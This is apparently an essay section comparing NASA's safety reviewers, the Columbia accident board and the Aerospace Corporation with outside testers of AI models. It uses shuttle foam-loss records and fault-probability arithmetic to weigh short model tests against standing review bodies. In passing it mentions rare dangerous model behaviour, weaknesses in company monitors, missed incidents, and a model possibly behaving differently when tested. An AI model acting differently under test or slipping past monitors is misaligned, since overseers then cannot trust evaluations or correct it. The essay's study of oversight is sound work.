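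### How the reviewers compare

| | The panel | Private testers | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Permanent; about four meetings a year | Three days to four weeks per model in the best-documented cases | Permanent, but with limited time per model; US companies can offer up to 30 days |
| Access to the thing itself | Visits NASA and contractor sites; runs no tests | Can run the model, sometimes without its safeguards | Can run the model, sometimes without its safeguards and in classified settings |
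| Access to records | Program records that NASA agrees to show | METR reads full risk reports and internal data at Anthropic; elsewhere testers mostly get answers to questions | No published evidence that they have read release records |
| Staff | Up to nine part-time members and two full-time staff | Small specialist teams; six METR employees work inside Anthropic | Technical specialists; the American centre is very small |
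| Appointment | NASA's Administrator chooses the members | The company chooses the tester, which hires its own staff | The government |
| Funding | NASA, about $725,000 a year | METR refuses payment for tests but accepts free use of models; others may take payment | About $80 million a year in Britain and $10 million in the United States |
| Power to delay | None | None | None |

The government institutes' access is less secure than the table suggests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warns that its access has been under threat. Another government can also interfere, a risk NASA's panel doesn't face, although NASA itself can refuse to show the panel a document. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report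 in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

### What a reader of the shuttle's records would have found

The piece of foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation over one of the fittings that joined the orbiter to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) confirmed foam loss from this spot on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures. An outsider who picked ten of those flights at random and read everything about them would have had a chance of 1 − (65/72)^10, or about 64 per cent, of finding at least one case. With twenty flights, the chance would have been about 87 per cent.

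The odds were worse for anyone reading the records before Columbia's last launch. Six of the seven losses had happened by then, but NASA had noticed only four. With four known cases in 71 flights, a reader had about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one in the records of ten flights, and about 69 per cent in the records of twenty.

An adviser would also be more likely to read papers on recent flights than to pick flights at random. NASA recorded no foam loss from the ramp between June 1992 and October 2002, and the launch table in *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) lists 44 shuttle flights from 1993 to 1999 alone. In 2001, an adviser who read the papers on the latest twenty flights would have found no such loss.

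Smaller foam losses were much easier to find. Photographs showed foam coming off some part of the tank on 65 of 79 flights, and the orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat tiles. NASA's original design rules prohibited debris from the tank's critical zone. A reader who knew this rule could have picked almost any flight and found reason to think NASA had broken it.

NASA's papers on foam loss contained few signs of alarm. Before the Challenger accident, engineers had written increasingly worried documents about the booster seals that failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no such trail for foam. NASA's classifications of foam loss became milder over time, and in October 2002 managers treated the latest case as an "action", which obliged the tank project to look for the cause but didn't hold up the next flight. They wanted an answer by 5 December, although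 they planned to launch the next shuttle on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's return. Anyone who compared the dates could have seen that NASA meant to fly twice before it had an explanation.

A newcomer would have had trouble finding all this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that the shuttle program's data sat in several databases with no convenient way to combine them, and one list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards. But access to the records would not have been enough, because the managers who set the deadline knew when the next shuttles would fly and had accepted the risk.

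### A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs

If an AI model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, a tester who runs it 3,000 times has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.26). Doubling the number of runs raises the chance to only 45 per cent. With 30,000 runs, which Apollo completed on a single task in three days, the chance is 95 per cent, but only if the fault can occur in that task.

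The company's incident log might reveal the fault at once. If employees and customers had already run the model a million times, the fault would have occurred about a hundred times. If the company's monitor checked a tenth of those runs and detected half the faults in them, about five cases would reach the log, and an outsider could read them in an afternoon. In this example, access to the log would help far more than another week of testing.

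Before a release there may be few records to review, because only employees have used the model. OpenAI partly addressed this by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 of those tasks should have appeared about five times. An outsider with access to the results could learn from those runs without needing the time or private data to repeat them.

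A log can also be incomplete, as the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor and the incident that Anthropic's first search missed show. An outsider should therefore ask for a random sample of raw transcripts along with the log.

### What the accident board could do

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the same agency as the panel and came to a very different view of its safety culture. It had 13 members, a staff of more than 120 and help from some 400 NASA engineers. In nearly seven months, its investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. If the staff worked full time throughout, they put in about 70 years of work, not counting the engineers. The panel's charter of November 2003 provided for three work-years of staff time a year, so its staff would have needed more than two decades to put in as much time.

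The board could also order NASA to do things, such as review all the film of earlier launches. The panel could have recommended such a review, but it had no particular reason to. The board knew from the launch film that foam had hit the wing, so it could look for earlier examples. This makes a direct comparison with the panel rather unfair.

GAO, which had criticised NASA's safety offices in 1990, had also been reassured. In 1996 it interviewed and surveyed managers, safety staff and engineers on the shuttle program, and reported that the culture encouraged people to raise safety concerns. The culture may have got worse by 2003, but people may also have been readier to admit its faults after seven astronauts had died. Either way, interviews before an accident can miss problems that investigators later find.

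### The Aerospace Corporation

No agency could keep an accident board permanently at work on every program. The US Air Force comes closer to this with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that has checked its rockets since 1960. The company's vice president for space launch described the process to Congress in Johnson (2003), *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*.

The corporation's engineers start work while the Air Force is still defining what it needs. They review thousands of components, procedures and test reports, and build their own computer models to check the contractor's results. Some of them follow the rocket from the factory to the launch site. The corporation then sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready. After the flight, it compares the data with its predictions. In 2003 it had about 3,450 employees, including 2,400 scientists and engineers, who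 had full access to the contractors' data.

Like the panel, the corporation can't stop a launch, since the Air Force commander makes the final decision. But its president has to say at the flight readiness review whether he agrees to go ahead. The contractor also has to show that the rocket is fit to fly, so the corporation doesn't have to prove that it will fail. Some people who worked on Starliner's test flight felt that NASA instead put the burden of proof on those who doubted the spacecraft.

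The accident board thought the arrangement worked. It reported that 2.9 per cent of launches that the corporation had checked failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. The figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum in September 2002.

The comparison isn't fair, because many commercial rockets were new. Three of them, Pegasus, Athena and Conestoga, failed on 7 of their 35 flights in the 1990s, or 20 per cent. Atlas and Delta rockets, whose designs went back to about 1960, failed on 7 of 148 flights, or just under 5 per cent. These totals come from Chang, who worked for The Aerospace Corporation. When the corporation predicts a rocket's reliability, it also assumes that rockets improve as engineers fly them and correct their defects. NASA (2013) explains that the agency had a policy on new commercial rockets in the 1990s because they so often failed on their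 first few flights.

The Titan family, which included the Air Force's main heavy rocket, failed on 5 of 38 flights in the 1990s. This 13 per cent failure rate is almost as high as the commercial figure. Not every Titan flight was military, but the 2.9 per cent clearly depends on which rockets and years the corporation counted.

The Air Force's cuts to its launch reviews offer a fairer test. Crosslink, the corporation's magazine, reported in 2007 that the Air Force had used separate teams to review its launches, in addition to the corporation's own checks. It largely abolished those teams in the mid-1990s to save money. Titans then flew 13 times in 1995–1997 without a failure, but failed on 3 of 8 flights in 1998 and 1999. The Air Force brought the reviews back in 2001 with a permanent team. By March 2007 it had reached 50 consecutive successful launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.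 If the true failure rate had still been 13 per cent, the chance of such a run would have been less than one in a thousand.

The improvement was real, but it didn't come only from the reviews. The Air Force had also started using new rockets and made it clearer who was responsible for a launch. The corporation's verification hadn't prevented the failures of the late 1990s, which Johnson blamed partly on poor teamwork.

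The reviewers found faults that a visiting adviser would probably have missed. One team discovered that a rocket motor's nozzle had fallen off a pallet before workers installed it. The manufacturer had judged the nozzle safe to use, but the team pointed out that its analysis ignored the forces of the fall. The manufacturer agreed to do more work. The team needed access to find the accident report and engineering skill to see the flaw in the analysis.

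### Three keys to a launch

In 2002 the RAND-supported task force on the shuttle's future proposed that an independent safety organisation hold one of three "keys" to every launch, alongside NASA and the main contractor. Covault (2002) reported in *Shuttle shakeup eyed for cost, safety goals* that the task force mainly wanted contractors to compete for the shuttle's work. According to Government Executive's *Alternate Trajectories* (2003), every option in the task force's December 2002 report included an independent safety office. NASA was still considering the options when Columbia broke up.

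Members of the task force argued that Challenger would never have launched if contractors had had a vote, because a NASA manager overruled objections from Thiokol, which made the boosters. Their argument leaves out the presidential commission's finding that Thiokol's managers gave way under pressure from NASA and recommended the launch, against the advice of their own engineers. Even with a vote, the company might have approved the launch.

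A third sign-off probably wouldn't have saved Columbia either. NASA's headquarters safety office already signed the certificate for every flight, and it signed after the foam loss of October 2002. A new safety organisation would have had to doubt something that almost everyone at NASA believed, and to do that it would have needed its own engineers and probably its own tests.

It would at least have removed a conflict of interest. The accident board found that one safety official at the Johnson Space Center acted for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at the same time. He also ran the safety review before each launch, so he was in effect assessing his own work.

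The accident board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the engineering standards, and only it could waive them. It would also study trends, decide "what is and is not an anomalous event," and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board drew partly on the Navy's submarine safety program, whose managers can't change a requirement without approval from the engineers responsible for it. Walter Cantrell, a member of the panel, had briefed the board on that program in April 2003.

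The power to classify events would have mattered most in October 2002, when managers with a launch date to meet declined to log the foam loss as an anomaly. Under the board's proposal, engineers without that schedule pressure would have made the decision. Logging the loss would have required NASA to deal with the foam before flying again, although the agency had closed earlier anomaly reports on weak evidence. A cautious reviewer would also probably use this power more often than a veto, because classifying an event is a much smaller step than refusing to approve a launch.

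AI companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as an incident. State laws require them to report some serious incidents, but a company's staff first have to recognise an event as one. An outside reviewer with the power to open an incident, and to require an explanation before the next release, would have more influence than any tester has now. The power to block releases would go further, but a reviewer might hesitate to use it when each week of delay costs the company money.

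In the best-documented AI cases, reviewers haven't needed more authority. When Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the model, and OpenAI fixed the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But those faults could be fixed before release, and nobody knows what a company would do about one that would take six months to fix.

### How far is an AI model like a shuttle?

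At the beginning of 2003, NASA had four orbiters and had flown the same basic design for almost 22 years, so a foam loss in 1983 was still relevant. AI companies replace their models within months and may change the safeguards after release. An incident log for one model may be a poor guide to the next, especially if the company has changed its training methods.

Ownership matters less than it seems in comparing the panel with outside reviewers of AI models. The public owned the shuttle, so NASA had no commercial reason to hide its design from the panel. The panel now reviews spacecraft that belong to Boeing and SpaceX. Private ownership slowed its access to records on commercial crew, but it eventually got the ones it needed.

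Launch reviewers and AI testers differ most in what they can test. High Frontier, a military space journal, points out that each rocket launch has only one chance of success and no test flight beforehand. Launch reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on records and ground tests. An AI tester can run the model itself thousands of times before its public release, although the model may behave differently in a test.

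The pace of AI releases is the best argument for short, repeated tests over a standing panel. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart, and a panel that met four times a year might have met only once in between. SecureBio reported a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra within four days of getting access. Launch reviewers have also had to adapt to faster customers. The Aerospace Corporation says in *Launch and Reentry Safety* that commercial launch companies have disrupted its traditional, comprehensive reviews, and it now offers a range of more flexible ones.

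The Air Force tried temporary review teams in the 1980s and gave them up. It assembled a large team for each mission, which assessed the risk and then disbanded. Crosslink reports that the teams often shared their results late, when serious problems were expensive to solve and few options remained. Permanent teams needed fewer introductory briefings and could pursue a problem from one launch to the next. They usually began work on a rocket a year before launch.

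A company's monitoring system, incident searches and staff surveys also last longer than any one model. METR's reviews found faults in all three that a three-day test of the model would not have revealed. Those faults can affect several releases in a row, so a standing group has a better chance of noticing them and checking whether the company has fixed them. But it also has more opportunity to absorb the company's attitudes, as the panel probably did with NASA's before the Columbia accident. The Air Force reduces this danger by having a separate review team report to the commander and brief the corporation's president.

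Short tests are therefore better for measuring what a new model can do, while a standing group is better for judging the company that releases it. METR's six employees inside Anthropic are the nearest thing in AI to such a group. The Air Force's permanent review team wasn't much bigger, with ten full-time members from the Aerospace Corporation in 2007, but it could borrow more of the corporation's engineers whenever it needed them.
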